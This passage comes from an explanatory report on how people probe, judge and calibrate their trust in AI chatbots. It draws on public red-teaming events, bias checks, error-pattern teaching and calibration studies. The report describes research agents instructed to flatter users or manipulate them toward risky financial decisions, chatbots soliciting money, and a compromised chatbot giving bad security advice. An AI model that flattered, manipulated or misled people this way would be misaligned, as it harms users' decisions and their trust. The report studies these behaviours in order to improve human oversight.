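The 79% combines failures that people didn't recognise with failures they recognised but didn't report. Someone who leaves without complaining may have seen that the answer was useless. Also, in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, which left no later turn in which to complain. Among the rest, the invisible share was 50%.

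The labels rest on AI judgement. Several models first tagged each turn with signals such as "user expresses frustration", and the annotator then worked from a summary of the tags without reading the conversation. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed in 94% of conversations on whether a failure had occurred and what kind it was (kappa 0.84). When they read the conversations directly, kappa was 0.62. Sharing a summary makes two annotators more likely to agree, but their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

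Even with these doubts, the study is a strong reason not to assume that a lack of complaints means a lack of failures. Visible failures were most characteristic of conversations about software, where a program that doesn't run exposes the mistake and many users are experts. A company that counted complaints might wrongly conclude that its chatbot was worst at programming, because programmers were the users best able to notice mistakes and most inclined to object.

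### What public events are for

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that the problems begin before any results are counted. They studied six exercises, including the first DEF CON contest, and found that organisers often left the purpose vague and disagreed about what counted as success. Organisers published examples of harmful output in only half of the cases. Testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same kind of risk because failures were easy to produce there, and left harder ones untested. The paper concludes that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a show of safety that reassures regulators without solving much.

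Defenders reply that public events have purposes besides measurement. AI Village told participants in the second DEF CON challenge that it wanted them to learn how professionals test and report on language models. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that such events bring in people who know local norms and give the public a say in how companies develop AI. They also argue that the events benefit small companies that can't afford their own red teams.

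These aims are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the charge, because each needs a different design. An event meant to teach should test what participants can do before and after, and the number of flags hardly matters. For accountability, the organisers have to publish the findings and the developer has to respond. Yet the results of one event that grew out of ARIA were never published, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, although about 40 people had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave there, at a conference in October 2024.

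The Singapore exercise does better by this standard. Its organisers wanted material for a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. They limited participants to three prompts because short examples are easier to reuse. The limit made the event less suitable for studying how bias develops over a long conversation, but the reason for it is clear. Feffer and colleagues ask organisers to make this kind of decision in advance, and their list of questions includes what the exercise is looking for and how anyone will know whether it succeeded.

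### Designs that allow comparison between models

IMDA says its exercise doesn't allow a direct comparison of the four models, because participants gave each one different prompts. Participants could also choose among the three models available to their country. If the participants who asked the boldest questions preferred one model, it would have received more flags for that reason alone.

| Design | What it can compare |
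|---|---|
| People choose the model and the questions | Nothing reliable about the models |
| Chance assigns each person to a model, and people choose their questions | How often each model fails the kind of people who took part |
| Everyone probes every model, in random order | The same, with fewer people, though they may reuse questions that worked |
| Every model gets the same questions, several times each | How often each model fails on those questions |

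In the last three designs, raters should judge a sample of all the replies, including ones nobody flagged, without knowing which model wrote them. Otherwise a model whose faults are hard to spot will again look better than it is.

Potts and Sudhof used a version of the last design. They sent 2,000 first messages from the WildChat users once to each of four newer models. The original replies had failed 41.7% of the time, and the newer models failed less than 10% of the time. Because every model answered the same messages, this is much better evidence of improvement than a fall in complaints, though Claude Opus 4.6 was both the annotator and one of the four models. The study also found that most of the remaining failures were invisible, but no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have objected to them.

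Organisers who reuse questions from a public event should also keep the ones that got good replies. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the same 1,000 questions, and whether one fails a question has no bearing on whether the other does. People probe the first model, and the organisers save only the 100 questions it failed. On those 100, the first model fails all of them and the second fails about 10. The second model therefore appears to fail a tenth as often, though both have the same failure rate on the full 1,000.

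## Which skills probing takes, and whether they can be taught

Two people who probe the same model can find very different things. Exercise organisers can recruit specialists, but most people who have to judge a chatbot do so alone, so it matters whether ordinary users can learn to probe well.

### Five skills

Probing well takes at least five skills:

| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Forming a testable suspicion | Suspecting that a chatbot gets train times wrong on public holidays, which a few questions could disprove, and not just that it is "unreliable" |
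| Changing one feature of a question at a time | Describing the same symptoms in a patient of 30 and in a patient of 70 |
| Recognising a fault | Noticing that a recipe for someone with coeliac disease includes ordinary soy sauce, which contains wheat |
| Checking against an outside source | Looking up a court case in a legal database instead of asking the chatbot whether the case exists |
| Generalising no further than the evidence allows | Doubting a chatbot's train times after several mistakes, without concluding that it also translates badly |

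A person can have one of these skills and lack another. A pharmacist might spot a dangerous dose at once but change three details between questions, and so never learn which one caused the mistake.

### One bias check from start to finish

With more time, Nadia could use all five skills to find out whether the chatbot suggests lower salaries to women. She would first narrow her suspicion to a claim that could turn out to be false. Her claim would be that the chatbot, on average, recommends a lower salary to a laboratory technician named Emma than to one named Jack when both have an offer of £34,000.

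She writes one message and changes only the name. She sends each copy in a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, because otherwise a reply to Jack could draw on what she wrote as Emma. She sends 20 copies under each name, alternating between the two in case the company updates the model partway through. She decides in advance to record the figure each reply recommends, or the midpoint if it gives a range. Without this rule, she might judge a vague reply biased when it goes to Emma but harmless when it goes to Jack.

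Suppose the replies to Emma average £36,900 and the replies to Jack £37,700, and the figures under each name have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of £1,000. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce between two such averages. With *s* for the standard deviation and *n* for the number of replies per name, it is:

SE = s × √(1/n + 1/n) = £1,000 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ £316

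The difference of £800 is about two and a half times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A rough 95% range for the true difference, two standard errors either way, runs from about £170 to £1,430. If Nadia had sent only three copies under each name, the standard error would have been about £816, and she could have concluded almost nothing from a difference of £800.

She now has good evidence that the chatbot treats the two names differently, but she doesn't know which of them gets the worse advice. To find out, she needs an outside source, such as a pay survey. If technicians with this experience usually earn about £37,500, the chatbot is advising Emma to ask for too little. If they usually earn £35,500, it may be encouraging Jack to ask for more than the employer will pay.

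Her result covers one job, one offer, one wording, one version of the model and two names. Emma and Jack may also suggest different ages or social backgrounds, so she can't yet say that the chatbot disadvantages women. If she can send only 40 messages, she would learn more about how it treats women in general from ten pairs of names with two copies per name than from one pair with 20 copies per name. Neither design would test the chatbot's medical advice.

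### How much depends on knowing the subject

Nadia needed no special knowledge to recognise a lower salary, but many faults are harder to see. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*. They used CheckMate, a platform on which people ask a language model to help them prove a theorem and then rate each of its replies. The participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, worked on undergraduate-level problems. They contributed 25 entries containing 261 exchanges with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using.

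Participants rated every reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and again for helpfulness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. One reply scored 2 for correctness because it contained several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it also outlined a correct proof and named a useful theorem. Other replies got full marks for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, which could happen when they were long-winded. Someone who judges a chatbot by whether its replies are useful could therefore overlook serious errors.

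Before each problem, participants also rated how confident they were of solving it by themselves. Some who had little confidence then rated a wrong reply as completely correct. Collins and colleagues describe these as individual instances, so the cases don't show how much more often beginners are fooled than experts. But these cases make the correlation of 0.83 harder to interpret. A person who misses an error will probably rate the reply as both correct and helpful, which raises the correlation even though the reply is wrong.

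Three specialists also questioned GPT-4 at length. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked it to construct mathematical examples. The model tended to give an example straight away and then justify it, often with flaws that he thought would be very obvious to a trained mathematician. A beginner might find the same justification reassuring. William Hart, a number theorist, gave the model hints on a problem about nested square roots and found that it could follow the suggested approach but kept making mistakes in school-level algebra. His knowledge helped him spot the errors and suspect more precisely what was going wrong.

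These models date from 2022 and 2023, and their mathematical mistakes are a poor guide to current systems. But mistakes may still be as hard for readers to spot, because those that remain in a better model may take more expertise to see.

People who had rarely or never used an AI system were more likely to paste in the whole problem, while more experienced users more often asked for a definition or a single step. A single step is usually easier to check than an entire proof, so knowing how to divide up a question may partly make up for knowing less mathematics.

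### Failure patterns worth teaching

People who can't recognise an error in a reply may still be able to recognise the kind of question on which a model often makes errors. A failure pattern is a describable type of input on which a model is wrong unusually often, such as word problems with fractions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which patterns are worth teaching:

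coverage = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern ÷ right answers within the pattern

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A pattern that includes 20 of the wrong answers and 40 right ones has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. Someone who knows the pattern and checks those 60 answers will catch 20 errors, whereas checking 60 at random would catch about six.

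A useful pattern needs both reasonable coverage and a reasonable error ratio. "Questions that require thought" might include all 1,000 answers, which would give it a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only 0.11, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A very narrow pattern with three wrong answers and one right one has an error ratio of 3 but covers only 3% of the errors. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which means that at least one in three answers that fit the pattern is wrong. They add that a lower ratio may justify a warning in medicine, where mistakes do more harm.

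### Why an earlier attempt found no benefit

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people when to rely on an AI system. Their software looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the system too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, participants attempted one case from a group and found out whether they and the AI had got it right. They then read the group's description, with advice on whether to use the AI for similar cases. Participants later repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

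The lessons improved people's accuracy on one task but not the other. When people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image-recognition system, those who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who didn't. When people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the figures were 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

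Mozannar and colleagues think part of the reason is that people were much less accurate than the language model. On the multiple-choice questions, people working alone were right 52.8% of the time and the model 72.9%. On the photographs, people and the AI were almost equal, at 78.5% and 79.0%, so a person who distrusted the AI had a fair chance of doing better than it. The researchers also point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which may already have warned people about some of the errors. Everyone, with or without lessons, first saw general information about the AI's accuracy, so the comparison measured only what the lessons added.

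A successful lesson can lower the joint score, as the pattern with 20 wrong answers and 40 right ones shows. A person who recognises the pattern, ignores the model and is right 53% of the time will get about 32 of the 60 questions right, compared with the model's 40. They have correctly learned where the model is weak, but their own answers are even less accurate. The same knowledge would help them if they could look up the answers or ask an expert.

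Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could predict the model's failures, without asking them to answer the questions themselves. They recruited 20 people from their own circle, mainly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants read 20 multiple-choice questions and recorded whether they would use the AI for each. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same 20 questions again. The descriptions and most of the questions came from the earlier study. The researchers added five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely.

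Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating failures (p = 0.0009, d = 0.88). The effect size, d, is large but isn't comparable with those from studies of separate groups. Judging by the p-value, it appears to be the average gain divided by the spread of individual gains rather than the spread of people's scores.

This is good evidence that people improved during the session, but weaker evidence that the descriptions caused all of the improvement. The study had no control group, and people may judge a question better the second time they see it. Participants' accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the taught patterns. They may have gained a better general idea of the model's ability, which they might also have gained from being told how accurate the model was.

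Results for individual subjects show that descriptions can mislead. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question. To benefit from a description, people also need to be able to tell which questions it covers.

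Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others. This suggests that such lessons most help people who know least about language models, although both groups were small. Teaching the general public may be harder than teaching friends and colleagues. In a pilot with paid online workers, many gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood them.

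The new measure is a plausible reason why this study found a benefit and the earlier one didn't, but the earlier study also differed in comparing separate groups of online workers. Stringham and colleagues also suspect that the earlier study taught inaccurate patterns. They used several methods to describe failure patterns they already knew existed, and another language model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions from the earlier study's method scored between 2.4 and 3.1, depending on the model and subject. Descriptions produced by simply giving a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.9 and 4.5. But the participants who improved in this study had studied descriptions from the earlier method, so inaccurate descriptions can't fully explain why the earlier study found no benefit.

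### Why the patterns expire

Failure patterns are specific to a model. Stringham and colleagues sorted the answers to 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each problem required. Five skills reached the error-ratio threshold of 0.5 for GPT-3.5-turbo, together covering 37.6% of its errors, while only one did for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. Someone who had memorised the five patterns and then switched to GPT-4o would be too suspicious of at least four kinds of problem and might miss new weaknesses. Both models are now old, so the lists are mostly of historical interest.

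The method of finding patterns in a model's errors stays useful after the patterns change. It consists of marking a large set of answers, sorting them by type and counting the errors in each type. One person with a chatbot can't do this in half an hour, but a company or a university could repeat it for every new model.

People also find it hard to work out patterns from examples. Mozannar and colleagues say they automated the descriptions because of an earlier experiment, in which participants had to put into words where an artificial AI system did badly. The researchers knew the right answer because they had built in the errors. Only half of the participants described the patterns accurately, and they performed significantly better than those who didn't.

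### Playing the part of a language model

If particular weaknesses don't last, it may be better to teach people how language models work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a game built for this purpose. The player acts as a language model in training and predicts the next word of a text, then imitates example answers, then chooses which of two replies people would prefer. A score changes after every choice, and short notes explain ideas such as why models make things up. The game takes about 15 minutes.

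The study included 274 adults in the United States, of whom 141 played LLMimic and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Afterwards, they all rated themselves from 1 to 7 on ten questions about AI literacy, the knowledge and abilities people need to use AI and judge it critically. The players averaged 55.22 points in total and the video group 51.44, a difference of just under 0.4 points per question. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the video group, so the game had no clear advantage over the video in making people more wary.

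Afterwards, each participant talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no stated cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting certain options. Participants knew they wouldn't lose real money. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among those who had played the game than among those who had watched the video. If half the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%.

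The literacy score did not explain this resistance, because people who rated their literacy higher were no less likely to be persuaded. The questionnaire may not have measured what the game taught. Alternatively, players may have learned to recognise persuasion without learning much about language models, since the game included manipulative messages and showed how a model can use emotional appeals.

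It is also unclear whether players became better judges or just harder to persuade. They were less likely to give in to each of the three agents, including the one raising money for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may make people resist good suggestions as well as bad ones. As a sign of better judgement, they note that players rated the hotel agent as more truthful than the video group did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). But the researchers had no standard for how truthful the agent was, so the players' rating may have been too high.

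### Children who build their own chatbots

Building a chatbot should be good practice for probing, because the builder can change its instructions and see what happens. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* by Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), 115 pupils, most aged 8 to 18, built 119 chatbots in three sets of workshops. They wrote rules for their chatbots and used sliders to set how confident, transparent, formal and assertive the replies would be. They then tested the chatbots, and classmates tried them too.

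The middle and high school pupils rated themselves in surveys before and after. Their ratings rose for understanding AI, being aware that chatbots make things up, and being able to build a trustworthy chatbot. Some pupils who knew that chatbots make things up still set their own to sound highly confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, middle school pupils chose an average confidence of 2.62 and high school pupils 2.29.

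Some pupils also had an unusual idea of trustworthiness. Of the 34 chatbots that middle school pupils built for hobbies, 10 gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose. One pupil built two chatbots, one that gave false answers and one that answered science questions, and considered both "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do. That is a reasonable way for a designer to judge whether a program works as planned, but it would be a bad rule for users, who usually want to know whether the answers are true.

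One pupil's test shows how easily someone can draw too much from an experiment. The pupil found that a chatbot rejected corrections when its confidence and assertiveness were both set high, but accepted them when both were set to the middle. The change in behaviour was real, but the pupil had moved both sliders at once and so couldn't know which one mattered.

The other pupil added a rule telling a chatbot to double-check its information, and thought this helped a lot with made-up answers. But the workshop software secretly inserted errors into replies when a pupil's instructions were vague, and stopped when the instructions became clearer. The new rule may have worked by making the software stop inserting errors. If so, what the pupil learned wouldn't hold for ordinary chatbots, and the pupil couldn't have discovered this from the conversation.

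Ozturk and colleagues had a language model score whether the chatbots followed their designers' instructions, and the average was 2.84 out of 4. They did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether pupils became better at finding wrong ones. The surveys show that pupils felt they knew more, but not that they had become better at probing.

### Testing the skill itself

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of skill. A lesson gives people new vocabulary, which can make them feel more capable before they are. A good lesson might also lower their self-ratings by showing them how much they had missed. In the experiment with displays of a model's internal state, people without a display became more confident without becoming more accurate.

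A direct test would give people a mix of sound and faulty replies before and after the teaching, with different questions each time, and count how many of each kind they identified correctly. A comparison group would spend the same time on something else. The test could also score how people probe, for instance by recording how often they changed only one feature between two questions or repeated a question before flagging a reply.

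These results also cover only the short term. Stringham and colleagues tested people in the same session as the lesson, and the teenagers who shifted their attention to identity after a lesson on bias did so within one afternoon. Fan and colleagues also measured only immediate effects, and call for longer studies to see whether they last. A second test a month later would show whether people still used what they had learned.

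To show whether the skills carry over, the later test should use a different model and have people predict its failures both before and after questioning it. If they have learned to probe, their second predictions should be better than their first. Someone who had only memorised the old model's weaknesses would tend to doubt answers that the new model gets right.

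## Whether the judgements are accurate enough to guide trust

People often rate how much they trust the model at the end of a probing session. Average ratings rose after free probing in the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues and fell in some other studies. Neither result alone shows whether people's trust became more accurate.

The same rise in trust can make a person's estimate of a model more or less accurate, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose a person thinks a model answers 70% of their questions correctly, probes it for half an hour, and raises the estimate to 80%. If the model is right 90% of the time on the tasks they use it for, their error falls from 20 points to 10. If it is right 60% of the time, their error grows from 10 points to 20. If it is right 75% of the time, their error stays at 5 points, but their estimate is now too high instead of too low.

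A group's average estimate can stay the same even when every participant becomes more accurate. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and one participant estimates 50% while another estimates 90%. After probing, both say 70%. The average is still 70%, but each person's error has fallen from 20 points to zero. To measure calibration, researchers have to compare each person's estimate with the model's measured accuracy on the same kind of task.

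### How well people judge single answers

Steyvers and colleagues made this comparison for individual answers in a study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine (2025). The 301 participants, all in the United States, each estimated, for 40 answers, the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Of the participants, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations and 179 read versions that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Participants could not question the models, so the study measures how well people judge answers they are given rather than how well they probe.

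The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model itself gave to its answer being right. They then scored people and models with the same measure of calibration error. It sorts judgements into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands:

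calibration error = Σ (share of judgements in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

For example, someone might give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and another 40 a 50% chance. If 42 of the first group (70%) and 24 of the second (60%) are right, the gaps are 20 and 10 points. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

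| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
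| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap between people and models was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM2, mostly because people were too confident. For GPT-4o mini it was only 0.024. But people were about equally bad at telling right answers from wrong ones with all three models, scoring an AUROC close to 0.6. A person who doubts 40% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would get that score. The discrimination gap between people and models ranged from 0.144 to 0.188.

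The choice of questions may exaggerate people's overconfidence. The researchers picked questions that covered the full range of model confidence, which made the test harder than usual for some models. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right but only 63% of the 336 in the study, so someone who accurately judged its usual performance would have seemed overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM2, where people's calibration error was largest, because PaLM2 got 51% right on the full set of multiple-choice questions and 50% on the study's selection.

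Participants who thought they knew a subject were about as accurate in their judgements as those who didn't. For GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and their calibration error was almost the same. Participants estimated their own knowledge, though, so real specialists might have done better.

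### Longer explanations and more honest wording

People became more confident in GPT-3.5's answers with each increase in the length of its explanations, but they got no better at spotting errors. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions, of about nine words, gave only the model's answer and its level of confidence. The AUROC, which measures how well people's confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions. The researchers found moderate evidence that length made no difference to this measure. This supports the worry that people judge a chatbot by surface cues.

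The model's wording had a more useful effect. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in one worded as "sure". The researchers therefore tested wording that matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. With the matched wording, people's calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the table shows.

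Participants saw a mixture of wordings, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match, so no participant used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.649 and their calibration error was 0.203, which is still better than with ordinary explanations but by a smaller margin. The gain could also be larger in real use, since people might learn over time that the wording was informative.

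This improvement came from changing the model's replies rather than teaching people to judge them. People probing an ordinary chatbot can ask for a confidence estimate, but Steyvers and colleagues note that a model's stated confidence tends to be less accurate than its internal confidence.

Better judgement didn't lead to better answers either. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise participants' accuracy, because those who suspected an answer was wrong usually didn't know the right one.

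### When trust falls

A fall in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model more than it deserved. Many researchers worry that people trust chatbots too much, so any fall can look like a success. Trust in AI fell after both the LLMimic game and the comparison video, for example, but the study did not measure how much trust was deserved.

*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about the reasons for a fall. It describes a workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic adults aged 18 to 24, 12 of whom attended both days. On the first day, participants had two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT about mental health and wrote about what was useful and what seemed wrong. On the second day, the researchers taught them a list of problem behaviours, such as validating users too readily and giving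 a false impression of privacy. Participants then designed chatbot features they wanted.

The 12 participants' average trust in information or advice from AI chatbots fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5. Five people each lowering their rating by one point would be enough to produce that drop. The workshop had no control group and measured trust with a single question.

Some of the fall seems warranted. One participant told ChatGPT that she was an international student, and it described her as an immigrant building a life in a new country. Two others played a Hispanic student whose white friend supported anti-immigration policies, and ChatGPT told them it was fine to stay quiet. They thought this advice ignored what was at stake. These are good reasons to trust ChatGPT less for advice that depends on someone's culture, but they are weak evidence about its advice on other subjects, which the survey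 question also covered. The list taught on the second day is a weaker reason to lower a rating, because it described things chatbots may do, not how often ChatGPT does them.

By contrast, participants' general attitude to AI became more favourable, from 3.23 to 3.59 out of 5, and their willingness to tell chatbots about themselves rose from 3.79 to 4.06 out of 7. The comparison is rough because the first survey asked about current habits and the second about future plans. Even so, people who trust a chatbot's advice less won't necessarily be more careful with the chatbot.

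It is much clearer that lower trust was more accurate in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, because the researchers had instructed the agent to manipulate people. It might, for instance, steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Afterwards, the 238 participants who saw the notes exposing its tactics rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.51 out of 7, compared with 5.02 among the 250 who did not see them (d = −0.84).

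However, every participant talked to a manipulative agent. Without a comparison group that talked to an honest one, the study can't show whether the notes helped people tell manipulative agents from honest ones or just made them suspicious. The notes were also unusually reliable, because the software took them from the agent's own plan for each reply. Outside the experiment, a program would have to detect manipulation from the text. When the researchers tried this, a language model's labels agreed with those of two human annotators barely more often than chance, with a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11. A tool that made so many mistakes could easily lower people's trust in honest replies.

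After the researchers revealed what the agent had been doing, trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Participants may have generalised too far. One agent with secret instructions is good evidence that a chatbot can be made to manipulate people, but it doesn't show how often ordinary assistants do so.

### Does better judgement change what people do?

An accurate judgement is of little use to someone who doesn't act on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone they knew. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. The third group's banner warned that the chatbot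 might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The banner that said only "AI" had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered trust, with effects between d = −0.11 and d = −0.18, and made people see the chatbot as less objective. These changes were accurate, given the chatbot's instructions. But the warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

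The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by d = 0.08 and d = 0.09, not far below the smaller effects on trust. The researchers had decided in advance that a benefit of 0.15 would be worthwhile, and the 95% confidence intervals for these two effects extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so the study doesn't rule out a small but worthwhile benefit. It shows that an accurate warning can lower trust without greatly changing what people intend to do.

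Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels did not reduce that feeling. They also suggest that people may accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that the flattery affects them personally. The manipulation study supports the idea that more specific warnings work better, since its notes named the tactic in a particular reply. People with notes moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the agent was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people without notes, and were less inclined to act on the advice (d = −0.52). But the two studies also differed in what was at stake, and people may find it easier to reject advice about money than praise for their own behaviour.

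People may also follow advice they doubt. In the study by Lit and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants acted on a compromised chatbot's bad security advice, and some of them may have doubted it. Computer logs recorded what people did, which is better evidence of reliance than a questionnaire. However, participants were instructed to create a password "based on the advice of the AI chatbot" and had no internet access. Some may have thought they were supposed to follow the advice, so the figures probably overstate how many people would do the same at home.

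### What people rely on

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a reply affect how much people rely on it. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with replies from an invented language model called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without supporting explanations, and with and without links to sources.

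| Feature of the reply | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but by less than with an explanation | Fell |

An explanation made people rely more on Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, so explanations didn't help them tell which answers were right, but sources did. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation had no contradiction or there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers did not add the contradictions, so something else about those three may have contributed.

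Contradictions are one of the few signs of error that people can find without knowing the subject. In an earlier part of the project, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and could ask it as much as they liked. One said they trusted it less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently. A probing exercise could therefore teach people to ask the same question twice and compare the replies. But in the experiment with Theta, people were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when a reply came with an explanation or sources, so they may be less likely to probe the replies they are most inclined to trust.

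Checking a doubtful answer elsewhere is probably the easiest way to act on good judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer in front of them.

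People who check everything, or nothing, make no use of their ability to tell which answers are doubtful. People who checked answers with other AI systems tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. The study did not assign people to different ways of checking, so the difference may reflect the kinds of people who chose each one.

Attempts to reduce reliance on wrong answers can also reduce reliance on right ones. Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice from a language model with three altered versions. The first carried a disclaimer, the second highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and the third guided people towards an answer without stating it. These changes generally reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on logic questions from a law school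 admission test, not on guessing the number of beans in a jar. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the model than after a right one.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Bo and colleagues conclude that whether to worry more about over-reliance or under-reliance depends on the task. A simple calculation shows why. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking, and *k* the share of wrong answers that checking would correct. Checking is worthwhile when:

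q × k × L > c

Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always works, and acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves time on average if the answer has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. The person whose estimate of the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% would have checked answers before probing and relied on the model afterwards. If the model is right 90% of the time, relying on it wastes an average of 2 minutes per answer, while checking takes 5, so probing improved the decision. If the model is right 60% of the time, relying on it wastes an average of 8 minutes per answer, so probing made the decision worse.

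The same change in trust might not matter if the times involved were different. If a wrong answer wasted 200 minutes, for example, the person should check whenever the chance of an error was above 2.5%, and both estimates would lead them to check. An error in someone's estimate does harm only when it leads them to check when they shouldn't, or not to check when they should.

Some people therefore don't need an accurate opinion of the model. If Nadia can look at a pay survey in ten minutes, and asking for too little could cost her hundreds of pounds a year, she should look at the survey whatever she thinks of the chatbot. Doubting the model doesn't help people who have no good way to check its answers. In the Steyvers study, participants who replaced the model's answer with their own did slightly worse than the model, so *k* was effectively zero for them.

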